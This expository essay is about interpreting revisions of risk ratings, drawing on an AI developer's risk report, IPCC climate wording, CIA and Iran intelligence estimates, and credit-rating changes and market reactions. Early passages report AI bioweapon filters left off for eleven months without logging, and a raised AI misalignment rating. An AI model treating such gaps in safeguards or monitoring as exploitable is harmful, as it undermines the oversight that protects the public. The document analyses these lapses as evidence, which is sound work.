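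A correction, or restatement, withdraws the old rating, so it should change your beliefs about the past, sometimes by a lot, but may not change your beliefs about the present. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters are an example. According to the commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the filters for contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so the absence of alarms during those eleven months was no evidence of safety. The company later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is some evidence about how much harm occurred, but weaker evidence about how much risk the company had been running. With the filters back on, the present risk could match the original rating.

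A correction should also lower trust in other ratings that rest on the same method. If one safeguard was off for eleven months and nobody noticed, a reader has reason to ask how the assessor knows the others are on.

### Would the assessor re-rate last year?

You can tell most of these cases apart by asking whether the assessor, knowing what she knows now, would give last year a different rating. If she would, she has learned something about a risk that was already there; otherwise, the risk itself has changed.

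| Reason | Would she re-rate last year? | The past | The present | The future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Yes, if the weakness was already there | Riskier than it seemed | Higher | Higher until someone fixes the weakness |
| New model | No | No change | Depends on the new model | Expect bigger revisions as evidence arrives |
| Safeguard | No | No change | Moves with the safeguard | Lasts as long as the change does |
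| Greater uncertainty | Only if the doubt reaches last year's evidence | Usually no change | Higher expected harm, same best guess | Should narrow with better evidence |
| New scale | The word, but not the estimate | No change | No change | Read new ratings with the new table |
| Correction | Yes | Rating was wrong when issued | Moves only if the error still matters | Less trust in the method |

The assessor may have done a good job even if the answer is yes. The damp patch made it more likely that the river wall had been weak the year before, but an inspector who said 10% then gave the right answer for the evidence available. A correction is different because the assessor could have got it right at the time, as Anthropic could have by checking its filters.

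Asking how the developer would now rate the earlier period also helps when several reasons apply at once. Suppose a developer replaces its model in March, has an incident with the new one in June, and raises its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August. If it would still call last year's risk "very low", the increase reflects the new model. If it would now call last year's risk "low" as well, the incident exposed a weakness that the old model shared, and the new model may not have added any risk.

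An assessor can't always say whether its new rating also applies to earlier periods. Anthropic, for example, raised its misalignment rating while thinking that its arguments probably still supported the old one, so it's hard to tell how it would now rate earlier months.

### Why the next revision should be hard to guess

If an assessor rates a risk at 19% but already expects to rate it at 25% next month, she has some reason to think 25% is closer to the truth, so she should say 25% now. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its present value is the average of its possible future values. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how AI language models revise their beliefs, bases a measure of rationality on this property.

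Carlsmith, a philosopher, applied the idea in 2023 to people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. Their increased worry makes sense if the model surprised them. If they could have expected it, they should have been more worried beforehand.

The rule is about averages, so a rise and a fall needn't be equally likely. With the weak prior of 0.1 leaks a year, there is a 91% chance of a quiet year, which lowers the estimate to 0.083. There is about an 8% chance of one leak, which raises it to 0.25, and about a 1% chance of more. Weighted by their probabilities, the new estimates average exactly 0.1. So an assessor of rare disasters who is doing her job well will usually lower her estimate slightly and occasionally raise it a lot. A run of small reductions before a sudden increase isn't a sign that she was complacent.

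Even when an assessor is calibrated overall, the direction of her last revision can still help predict the outcome. Suppose events she rates at 20% after a rise happen 30% of the time, and events she rates at 20% after a fall happen 10% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, the events she rates at 20% happen 20% of the time overall, but anyone who looks at the direction of her last revision can predict better than she does. The last revision stops being useful only when she is calibrated within each group.

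A verbal rating that has just changed can be likely to change back even when the estimate behind it isn't expected to move either way. Suppose the intelligence analyst's estimate has just risen from 19% to 21%, which changes her wording from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", a term that covers 20% to 45%. If her estimate moves in very small steps and is as likely to go up as down, the chance that it reaches 45% before falling back to 20% is only 1 in 25. Her next change of word will therefore probably be a reversal, whereas the trend effect leads people to expect another rise.

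If an outsider can predict an assessor's revisions, the pattern usually points to a particular fault. If rises tend to follow rises, she is probably reacting too slowly or spreading each change over several revisions, as credit-rating agencies seem to do. If her estimate tends to fall after it rises, she is overreacting.

Researchers can test for this by comparing each change in an agent's belief with the belief it held just before. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this check, taken from *Martingale Score*, to AI agents. A rational agent's changes should show no relation to the belief it started from. If high beliefs tend to go higher and low ones lower, the agent is reinforcing what it already believed, and if they tend to move back toward the middle, it had overreacted.

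Another check needs only the sequence of estimates. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that a rational person's beliefs move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. For an event with probability p, uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. An estimate that starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so its total movement until the outcome is known should average 0.16. If it goes from 20% to 50% and back, twice, it has already moved 0.36, and the uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such path could be bad luck, but an assessor whose estimates often move this way is reacting to noise.

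In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. An organization could therefore overreact to a minor scare and underreact to a major one.

These tests need many revisions, and an AI developer that has published only a few ratings won't have enough. They also assume that the question stays the same. If each report rates a newer and more capable model, the ratings could rise every year without any error by the assessor, because each one covers a different model. But a rating meant to cover the next five years should already allow for the models the assessor expected, so their release doesn't explain a rise.

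### Counting one incident twice

The reader in the river town who saw the photograph of the damp patch in June had no reason to raise her estimate again when the council acted on it in August. In the gamma example, a reader with the weak prior who hears about a leak in the news moves from 0.1 to 0.25. If the regulator then raises its rating because of that leak and she counts the revision as a second leak in the same year, she moves to 2.5/6, or 0.42. She now expects a leak every two or three years from the evidence of one leak.

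Databases can contain the same mistake. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The monitor labeled a news article about the revised rating as an incident or hazard, although Anthropic had raised the rating because of earlier incidents. Someone who counted entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous could count the same events twice.

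A report's coverage date should help readers avoid this, but it isn't always reliable. Mowshowitz gives the coverage date of Anthropic's August report as July 15, 2026, but the British government tests that weighed most in the revision ran from July 25 to 28, according to the cybersecurity blog. A reader who relied on the coverage date would have assumed the rating didn't include those tests and might have counted them twice. It is safer to look for the events named in the notice.

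A revision can still be informative if the assessor has seen evidence that the public hasn't. To judge how informative, a reader can compare how likely the revision would be if that evidence was bad with how likely it would be if the evidence was reassuring. Suppose that after a widely reported incident, a developer would raise its risk rating 95% of the time if its private evidence was bad and 80% of the time if it was reassuring. A reader who sees the rating go up should multiply the odds of bad private evidence by only about 1.2. If the rating stays the same, the reader should divide those odds by four.

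## What revisions by climate and intelligence assessors show

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies define their rating terms and have publicly revised well-known judgments. These revisions are a good test of the reading method because readers can check the wording against a published table and, in most cases, the stated reasons.

### From "likely" to "unequivocal"

Since 2001, each major IPCC report has used a stronger word for the human role in global warming. McSweeney (2021) collects the successive versions in *IPCC*, a comparison for the climate website Carbon Brief.

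| Report | The claim | The word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | likely | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | very likely | above 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | extremely likely | 95–100% |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | unequivocal | none, stated as fact |

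The change from 2001 to 2007 is the easiest to interpret because the claim stayed almost the same, the IPCC (2007) quoted its old conclusion next to the new one, and the 2001 bands, unlike today's, didn't overlap. A footnote in *Summary for Policymakers* (Albritton, Allen and colleagues, 2001) defined "likely" as 66–90% and "very likely" as 90–99%, so the estimate must have crossed 90% when the wording moved from one to the other. The odds grew about fivefold between the midpoints of those bands, but a move from 89% to 91% would have produced the same change in wording.

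The IPCC didn't say how much of the change came from new data. It listed longer and better records, a wider range of observations, better climate simulations and new attribution studies, which test whether the observed changes fit human causes but not the alternatives. The temperature record was only about five years longer than in 2001, so the extra years probably explain little. More of the change seems to have come from studying more aspects of the climate. By 2007, researchers could detect a human influence on ocean warming, average temperatures over individual continents, temperature extremes and wind patterns. The IPCC called the evidence "substantially stronger" than in 2001 in its attribution chapter.

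In 2013 the bottom of the band rose from 90% to 95%, which raised the minimum odds from 9:1 to 19:1. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an estimate of 96% would have fit the ratings in both reports. The claim also changed, from the effect of greenhouse gases in 2007 to human influence as a whole in 2013, which includes the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles, many from burning fuel).

That change of wording probably made little difference to the rating. In *Human Influence on the Climate System*, a chapter of the next IPCC report, Eyring, Gillett and colleagues (2021) put the likely warming from greenhouse gases alone at 1.0–2.0°C and from all human influence at 0.8–1.3°C. The first range is twice as wide because researchers find it hard to separate the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols. But both ranges lie entirely above half of the observed warming of about 1.06°C, so either claim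 would have earned a high rating. Eyring and colleagues list the evidence behind the 2013 word as rising greenhouse gas concentrations, the extra energy that stays in the climate system, the observed warming and physical understanding, but they don't say how much each contributed to the upgrade.

The 2021 sentence makes a different claim from the earlier ones, so it isn't a further step on the same scale. In 2013 the IPCC rated how likely it was that humans were the dominant cause of the warming. In 2021 it stated that humans have warmed the climate, which would be true even if they had caused only a fifth of the warming. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* allows a finding to be written as a statement of fact or with a calibrated term, and "unequivocal", the word used in the 2021 sentence, isn't on the likelihood scale. According to *Framing, Context and Methods*, by Chen, Rojas and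 colleagues, the IPCC first used the word in 2007 to describe the warming itself, not its cause.

The 2021 figures give a rough probability for the 2013 claim. If humans caused less than half of the observed 1.06°C, their contribution was below 0.53°C. Suppose the estimate follows a bell curve with two-thirds of the probability between 0.8°C and 1.3°C, about the least that "likely" allows. The chance of a contribution below 0.53°C is then about 2%, so the 2013 claim would have a probability of 98% or more, which is still "extremely likely". The time periods differ, since the 2021 figures start from 1850–1900, but most of the warming has happened since 1950.

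The 98% also reflects a good deal of caution. The range of 0.8–1.3°C covers the 5–95% ranges of all the attribution studies that Eyring and colleagues relied on, so they could have called it "very likely". They chose "likely" because the studies might share errors, for example by underestimating natural variability or relying on too few independent models. If treated as a 5–95% range, the same range would put the chance of a contribution below 0.53°C at roughly 1 in 3,000, and the claim would have been "virtually certain". Both figures depend heavily on assuming a bell curve, but the difference between them comes entirely from doubt about the method.

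Politics had some influence on the final wording, because government delegates approve the summary line by line. McSweeney cites a record of the session in which Luxembourg proposed "unequivocal", several countries supported it, and Saudi Arabia, China and India objected before a compromise passed. The scientists' own chapter also uses "unequivocal", so the word was not only a diplomatic result.

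The IPCC explained its revised estimate of the amount of warming more clearly. It put the latest decade at 0.78°C above 1850–1900 in 2013 and at 1.09°C in 2021. According to a footnote in the 2021 summary, about 0.1°C of the increase came from better datasets and methods and "does not represent additional physical warming". Another 0.19°C came from eight more years of warming. Readers can therefore tell that about a third of the change was a correction to the measurement. Twenty years earlier, Albritton and colleagues had raised the estimate of past warming by 0.15°C and named the same two causes, but did not say how much each contributed.

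A similar sentence about the attribution rating would have prevented most misreadings of the 2021 report. It might have read, "We now state as fact that people have warmed the climate, and we still think it extremely likely that they caused most of the warming since 1950."

### A range that moved down and back up

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's "likely" range for it was 2–4.5°C in 2007, 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 and 2.5–4°C in 2021. The lower end rose by 1°C in the last revision, whereas anyone who extended the trend after 2013, as the students in the forecasting experiments tended to do, would have expected it to fall again.

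The 2013 change was also smaller than it looked. In 2007 the IPCC called a sensitivity below 1.5°C "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10%. In 2013 the likely range started at 1.5°C, which left at most about a third of the probability outside it. If that third was split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a value below 1.5°C was at most about 17%. That is a modest shift toward milder outcomes. The top of the range didn't move, so planners whose costs depend mainly on the worst cases had no reason to relax.

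The IPCC gave a best estimate of about 3°C in 2007, none in 2013, and 3°C again in 2021. McSweeney reports that the 2021 report's narrower range broadly reflects a major 2020 study. A useful notice in 2021 would have been: "The range is half as wide as in 2013 because we have better evidence, and our best estimate is the same as in 2007."

The IPCC has also switched from a likelihood rating to a confidence rating. In 2013 it rated a collapse this century of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water to Europe as "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. In 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. Under IPCC guidance, as McSweeney points out, a finding like this suggests that the IPCC lacked the evidence to give a likelihood. The new wording means that readers should put less trust in the 10% ceiling, not that collapse had become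 more probable. This raises the expected harm for anyone who had relied on that ceiling.

### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

For years the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said it could not conclude whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory incident or from nature. On January 25, 2025, it announced that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin". In a statement quoted by CBS News, it expressed "low confidence" in this judgment and said both explanations "remain plausible".

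Several outlets reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) cites a source who told NBC News that analysts had reviewed existing information. Fortune (2025) described new analyses of intelligence about the virus's spread and scientific properties. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* gives what is probably the main reason, which is that CIA director William Burns asked his analysts for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration. His successor, John Ratcliffe, ordered the assessment's release two days after he was sworn in. The review had begun under Burns, although the timing of the release looks political.

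A useful test here is whether the assessor would also re-rate last year. If the evidence was the same in 2023 and Burns had asked then, the analysts might well have given the same answer. In that case, the change from "can't conclude" to "more likely" came mostly from removing the option of not choosing. An agency at 52% can honestly say that it can't decide and, when pressed, that one side is more likely.

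"More likely than a natural origin" means a probability above 50% if those are the only two explanations. Some news outlets used stronger wording. NBC wrote that the CIA had concluded "it's likely" that the virus leaked from a lab, which means at least 55% on the official American scale. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) quoted the CIA's sentence in full but summarized it as "the likely origin". The Daily Mail presented the leak as certain in a headline that began "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, judged that the headline misrepresented the CIA's assessment.

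News stories also gave "low confidence" different meanings. Fortune described the evidence as "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", which is close to the official meaning. CP24 (2025) wrote in its headline that the agency had "low confidence in its own finding", which makes it sound as though the CIA partly doubted what it had just announced. The CIA's wording made this misreading easier because it put the likelihood and the confidence in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids in analysts' reports.

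The CIA's announcement should have slightly raised the estimate of a research-related origin for a reader who had already followed the public evidence, since the CIA can see intelligence that the public can't. Suppose the reader gave that origin a 40% chance, and that the CIA, if forced to choose, would lean toward it 60% of the time if it was true and 45% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement then multiplies the reader's odds by 1.33 and raises the estimate to 47%. Both CIA percentages are guesses, but a low-confidence judgment on old evidence can hardly justify a much larger ratio.

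The CIA could have added, "We have no new intelligence, and if the director had asked us to choose a year ago, we would probably have given the same answer." Only the CIA knows whether the second half of that sentence is true, so readers needed to hear it from the agency.

### Iran's weapons program, 2005 and 2007

In the Iran case, the evidence had changed. US intelligence agencies judged in 2005, with "high confidence", that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with "high confidence", that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A reader who tracked only the confidence level would have seen no revision.

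Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes how the assessment of Iran changed. By June 2007 a draft was nearly ready, with essentially the same judgments as in 2005. Then significant new information arrived. The team stopped to reassess the old and new information together and to check whether Iran might have planted the new material to deceive them. The final version ran to 140 pages, with 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative explanations.

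The revision was partly a correction, because the agencies had learned something about 2003 that would now lead them to rate 2005 differently. But the two judgments were not exact opposites. The earlier one was about Iran's determination and the later one about its activity, and a government can pause a program while still wanting the weapon. The agencies wrote that the halt suggested Iran was "less determined" than they had been judging since 2005.

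The new judgment also covered less than it seemed to, because a footnote defined the weapons program as design work, weaponization and covert uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment. The United Nations sanctions concerned enrichment, which also set the pace toward a bomb because making the material is harder than designing the weapon. The agencies' estimate of that pace had hardly changed. In 2005 they thought Iran could have enough material by the end of the decade if it progressed faster than it had until then. In 2007 they put the earliest date at late 2009, which they called "very unlikely", and thought 2010–2015 more probable.

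Other judgments in the same estimate had lower confidence:

- moderate to high that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open
- moderate that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007
- moderate, for the Energy Department and the council that wrote the estimate, that the halt covered the whole program

Most of this was lost when the White House released the key judgments on December 3. President Bush called the opening words "eye-popping", and Iran's president claimed a "great victory". Bush wrote later that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China, although the agencies had credited international pressure for the halt. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* described a halt in weapons work as a halt in ambitions, although the agencies had written that they did not know Iran's current intentions. Mother Jones' *New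 Iran NIE Shocker* dropped the word "weapons" when it quoted the first judgment, which implied that Iran had halted its entire nuclear program.

The opening sentence stated the change because new analytic standards, meant to help readers, required the agencies to point out changed judgments. The agencies had also expected a classified document for officials who knew the subject, and Bush decided to publish it only days after they had approved the text. The released version ended with a table comparing the 2005 and 2007 judgments, but this didn't prevent the misreadings. Because that version left out the evidence, Phillips (2008) could write in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that nobody knew what had prompted the reversal.

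Treverton thinks the summary should have opened with a warning about what it didn't cover. One sentence could have given that warning and announced the change: "New information shows that Iran stopped designing a weapon in 2003, but it is still enriching uranium, and our estimate of when it could have enough for a bomb has barely changed."

Hostile readers would still have quoted only half of it, and Treverton accepts that no wording can make an estimate on a controversial subject safe from misuse. But the agencies themselves separated the two halves, putting enrichment in a footnote and in later judgments, where even a careful journalist in a hurry could miss it. Senior officials were still repeating the judgment itself in early 2012, and someone who had changed only their view of the weapons work in 2007 would not have needed to reverse that change.

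## What changes in credit ratings show

Researchers have measured changes in credit ratings more thoroughly than any other kind of small verbal revision. A single agency changes about a thousand corporate ratings in a year, investors reprice the companies' bonds and shares within days, and readers can later count how many of the companies failed to pay their debts. Climate and intelligence judgments also use words that readers can check against a published table, but readers can rarely count how often those judgments came true.

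### Letters, notches and default rates

A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower can and will pay its debts on time. Three agencies dominate the business: S&P (formerly Standard & Poor's), Moody's and Fitch. On S&P's scale (S&P Global Ratings, 2025), AAA means an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, AA "very strong", A "strong" and BBB "adequate". BB, B, CCC and CC mark increasing vulnerability, and D means default. Plus and minus signs split each letter grade from AA to CCC into three, and a notch is one step on this finer scale, such as from BBB to BBB-. Investors call ratings of BBB- and above "investment grade" and lower ratings "speculative grade".

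None of these definitions contains a probability. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009), a rating expresses a relative ranking of creditworthiness. The probabilities are calculated later by counting defaults. S&P's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives the share of companies in each grade that defaulted within a year, going back to 1981.

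| Grade at start of year | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% |
| A | 0.05% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0% | 4.24% | 0.17% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% | 1.72% |
| CCC or C | 26.12% | 0% | 49.46% | 28.36% |

On average, the yearly default rate was four times as high at BB as at BBB, and five times as high at B as at BB. Each letter grade spans three notches, so a one-notch downgrade in this range goes with a rise of roughly 60–75% in default risk. That is less than a doubling, which most published risk scales count as a small step.

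The five-year figures are similar. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) gives historical five-year default rates of 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-, three notches lower, which is a factor of about 1.8 per notch. The paper's figures for 2019 were 0.68% and 3.44%. The BBB- rate therefore fell by a third without any new definition of the grade, presumably because the average had come to include calmer years.

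The default rate behind a letter can also jump from one year to the next. In 2007, 0.25% of B companies defaulted, and in 2009, after the financial crisis, 10.87% did. A company that kept its B rating over that period had become far more likely to default. The order of the letters is steadier. S&P measures it with the Gini ratio, which would be 100% if the ratings ranked companies perfectly by who went on to default. The ratio averages 83% over one year and 72% over five.

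A single default is weak evidence about whether a rating was right. In November 2026, S&P Global Ratings (2026) lowered Ueno Bank of Paraguay directly from BB to D after the country's central bank intervened. S&P rates more than a thousand BB companies, and on average about one in 180 defaults within a year, so it should expect several such defaults in an ordinary year.

### One row of a migration table

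A migration table shows where the companies in each grade stood some time later. In S&P Global Ratings' one-year table, out of every 10,000 companies that began a year at BBB, 8,733 were still there at the end, 305 had risen to A and 7 had risen to AA. Another 321 had fallen to BB, 40 to B and 9 to CCC or lower, and 14 had defaulted. S&P no longer rated the other 571, often because they had repaid their bonds or merged with another company.

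Downgrades were only a little more common than upgrades (370 against 312), but they mattered more. Going by average default rates, an upgrade from BBB to A lowers the yearly chance of default by 0.09 percentage points, while a downgrade from BBB to BB raises it by 0.42 points.

The row leaves out moves within a letter, such as from BBB to BBB-. When S&P counts those too, across all grades, about 72% of ratings are unchanged after a year, 8.5% are higher, 10.9% are lower, and the rest have defaulted or been withdrawn. The average downgrade since 1981 has been 1.7 notches, so a downgrade is usually one or two notches.

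### Outlooks and watchlists

Agencies also publish forecasts of their own rating changes. An S&P outlook can be positive, negative, stable or "developing", which means the rating could rise or fall. A negative outlook means S&P sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, generally within two years for an investment-grade borrower and one year for a speculative-grade one. S&P puts more urgent cases, such as a borrower that has just announced a merger, on its CreditWatch list when it sees at least a one-in-two chance of a rating change within 90 days. These thresholds come from S&P's 2009 criteria, republished in 2016.

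Negative outlooks are less alarming than they sound. About 11% of ratings fall in an average year, so roughly one in five would fall over two years anyway. A negative outlook raises that chance to one in three or more, so S&P could be right to issue one even if two out of three were not followed by a downgrade. Suppose a one-notch downgrade multiplies default risk by 1.6, has a one-in-three chance of happening, and is the only realistic change. The average default risk is then 1.2 times what the current rating alone implies, which is well short of a full notch.

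S&P bases the letter on the scenario it considers most likely, not on an average over possible scenarios, and uses the outlook to cover what could happen if that scenario fails. If every realistic surprise is a bad one, the letter alone is too optimistic on average, and an outsider who knows the outlook can predict the direction of the next revision. This does not mean anyone made a mistake, but a reader who ignores the negative outlook loses part of the estimate.

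CreditWatch has a few features that are easy to misread:

- A listing can follow a change in S&P's own criteria, so a company can land on the watchlist without having done anything.
- The change it warns of may be several notches. Where appropriate, S&P publishes the range of ratings that could result.
- If S&P is certain that a rating must change but not by how much, it moves the rating at once to its current best estimate and then keeps it on CreditWatch.

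Many rating changes come without either warning. S&P's criteria tell analysts not to hold back a change merely to signal it first.

### Why agencies move late

Agencies try to rate "through the cycle", looking past changes they expect to be temporary. They also tend to wait when the effect of an event is uncertain, as with a proposed merger, or reversible, as with a dip in profit margins. Stable ratings suit investors whose rules forbid holding bonds below a certain grade, since they don't have to sell in every slump and buy back in every recovery. Even in 2009, when nearly 10% of speculative-grade companies defaulted, 63% of all S&P's corporate ratings were the same at the end of the year as at the start.

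The drawback is that ratings often follow the news. Raters cited new developments for only 10% of 30 downgrades drawn at random from 2001 to 2004. For the rest, they cited longer-term trends or information that was already public. Sometimes events move too fast for a slow rating method. S&P rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB+ one year before it collapsed in March 2023.

S&P writes that its priority is "always to get the rating appropriate as quickly as possible". *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) compared agency ratings with statistical models that predicted default over different periods. The agencies' long horizon only partly explained why their ratings were stable. More of the stability came from their habit of waiting to change a rating and then making only part of the change.

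That habit should produce rating momentum, the tendency of a company that an agency has just downgraded to be downgraded again. An ordinary migration table predicts a company's next move from its current grade alone. In *Analyzing Rating Transitions and Rating Drift with Continuous Observations*, Lando and Skødeberg (2002) used S&P's records to test whether a company's previous rating and the time it had spent in its current grade also helped predict that move. Both did, especially for downgrades.

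If one company fell to BBB- last spring and another has been there for ten years, the first is more likely to be downgraded again. This difference would not exist if the assessor's ratings were calibrated separately for recently downgraded companies and for companies with stable ratings.

Momentum is hard to see in the published tables. Applied three times, S&P's one-year table predicts that 67% of BBB companies will still be BBB after three years, and the actual figure is 68%. Companies that have just moved are a small part of each grade, and the table pools them with the rest, so such a table can fit well and still mislead about a company with a recent downgrade.

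In S&P's chart of the path to default, the median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default, B- nine months before and CCC about a month before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chart includes only companies that defaulted and would slope downward even if one downgrade did not make another more likely. A fair test also has to follow the companies that recovered.

### How prices react

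If a downgrade gives investors new information, the company's share price should fall when the agency announces it. Researchers look for an abnormal return, which is the part of a price change that the movement of the whole market doesn't explain. Holthausen and Leftwich (1986), in *The effect of bond rating changes on common stock prices*, found an average two-day abnormal return of −2.66% for downgrades and +0.08% for upgrades, and could not distinguish the upgrade figure from zero. Dichev and Piotroski (2001) later found −1.97% for downgrades and +0.48% for upgrades over three days.

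Holthausen and Leftwich offered two explanations for the asymmetry. Missing a default embarrasses an agency more than missing a recovery, so agencies may work harder to get bad news out early. Companies also announce their own good news, so an upgrade adds little. Default rates suggest a third reason. From the middle of the scale, a step down changes the chance of default by several times as many percentage points as a step up, so the two announcements shouldn't have equal effects even if they are equally surprising.

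Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992), in *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices*, found that bond prices reacted to both upgrades and downgrades, while share prices reacted only to downgrades. The effects weakened when they left out announcements that coincided with other news about the company, so some of the apparent reaction to a rating change is a reaction to the event that caused it.

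How a downgrade affects the share price also depends on the agency's stated reason for it. If a company borrows heavily to buy back its own shares, its bonds become riskier because the same profits have to cover more interest, but its shareholders may gain at the bondholders' expense. A downgrade for that reason isn't necessarily bad news for shareholders, and it may contain no new information, since the company has already announced the borrowing. Goh and Ederington (1993), in *Is a Bond Rating Downgrade Bad News, Good News, or No News*, separated downgrades by the reason the agency gave. Share prices fell on downgrades for worsening financial prospects, but not on downgrades for a change in borrowing. An investor who knew only that a rating had fallen a notch could not have told which kind of downgrade it was.

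Investors also react to the first warning. *Bond Review and Rating Change Announcements* (1997) found that share prices fell significantly when an agency announced a review for possible downgrade. The downgrade that followed had a negligible effect because share prices already reflected the news.

Since then, investors have gained a faster source of information about default risk, the price of credit default swaps. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so their prices track traders' daily view of the risk. During a rating review, swap prices tend to rise if the review will end in a downgrade and fall if the agency will confirm the rating, and they change little in the last quarter of the review. In *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?*, Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai (2012) studied rating changes from 1998 to 2007 and found that a company's shares reacted significantly less to a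 downgrade once swaps on its debt began trading.

A small price reaction therefore means that the announcement added little to what investors already knew, and it can follow even a large change in risk. Prices react more when the agency knows more than investors do. In 2000 a US rule stopped companies from passing private information to favored investors but exempted the rating agencies, and Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes afterward.

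### Two changes of scale

In April 1982, Moody's added the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to most of its letter ratings, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. It did this for all bonds at once and without notice, and not in response to any change at the companies. Kliger and Sarig (2000) used this as a natural experiment in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, because any price movement had to come from investors learning more about an opinion that Moody's already held.

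Bond prices rose when the new grade was better than investors had expected and fell when it was worse. Share prices moved the other way, and the combined value of the company's debt and equity didn't change. That pattern makes sense if investors had revised their view of the company's risk, since higher risk shifts value from lenders to shareholders.

This is an exception to the rule that a scale change shouldn't alter anyone's beliefs about the risk. The rule holds when an organization only renames its bands or moves a threshold, but a finer scale reveals part of the estimate that the old word hid. An investor who saw a bond go from A to A3 learned that Moody's had considered it a weak A all along. She should have lowered her opinion of the bond's past and present credit quality, even though the company was no worse than the day before.

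The second experiment came in 2010. Moody's had graded American states, cities and other public bodies on a separate scale, which mainly compared them with one another. Public bodies default so rarely that a city rated A was much safer than a company rated A. That spring Moody's moved them to its global scale, which raised tens of thousands of ratings, some by up to three notches. It told investors that these were not upgrades and that its view of the borrowers' credit quality hadn't changed.

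The new ratings still affected local economies. In *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) compared local governments whose ratings had been raised by the change with those whose ratings had not. Governments with raised ratings could borrow more and spent more, which raised local employment and income. Each extra dollar of spending added an estimated $1.90 to local income.

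Some investors may have been fooled by the new label, and others follow rules that refer to letters, whatever the letters mean. But an investor who had read a city's A as if it were a company's A had been overestimating the risk for years, and the new letter corrected her error. The experiment can't separate these groups, but it does show that a new word can have effects even when investors are explicitly told that the risk hasn't changed.

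### Three downgrades of the United States

All three large agencies have taken the United States down one notch from the top grade, over a period of 14 years.

| Agency | Date | Change | Warning beforehand | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | August 5, 2011 | AAA to AA+, negative outlook | Negative outlook in April, CreditWatch in July | Political brinkmanship over the debt ceiling, and a savings plan too small to stabilize the debt |
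| Fitch | August 1, 2023 | AAA to AA+, stable outlook | Negative watch in May | Expected growth in deficits and debt, and an erosion of governance |
| Moody's | May 16, 2025 | Aaa to Aa1, stable outlook | Negative outlook from November 2023 | More than a decade of rising debt and interest costs |

The 2011 downgrade is the disputed one. S&P sent the Treasury a draft on the afternoon of August 5, and officials there found that it overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years. S&P had subtracted the savings in a new budget law from a baseline in which spending grew faster than in the forecast used to calculate those savings. It corrected the figures, which lowered its projection of 2021 debt from 93% of GDP to 85%, but still announced the downgrade that evening.

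The Treasury accused S&P of keeping its conclusion and changing its reasons. S&P replied that it looked mainly three to five years ahead, where the error made little difference. By its figures, correcting the error lowered projected debt in 2015 from 81% of GDP to 79%. I find that reply more convincing than it sounds, because two points of GDP is a weak basis for any rating. But if a $2 trillion change in the forecast couldn't affect the decision, the decision must have rested mostly on S&P's judgment of American politics, and readers needed to know that to decide how much weight to give the rating.

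Investors gave S&P's downgrade of US government debt little weight as a forecast of default. On the next trading day American shares fell by nearly 7%, but investors bought US government bonds, and the yield on the ten-year bond dropped from about 2.6% to 2.4%. S&P removed the negative outlook in 2013 without cutting the rating again.

The record of corporate defaults can't show who was right. In S&P's data, no company has defaulted within a year of holding a AAA rating, and only about one in 5,000 has done so from the AA grades. S&P Global Ratings cautions that AAA and AA+ companies are both highly unlikely to default. A government that borrows in a currency it issues is also a different kind of borrower from a company.

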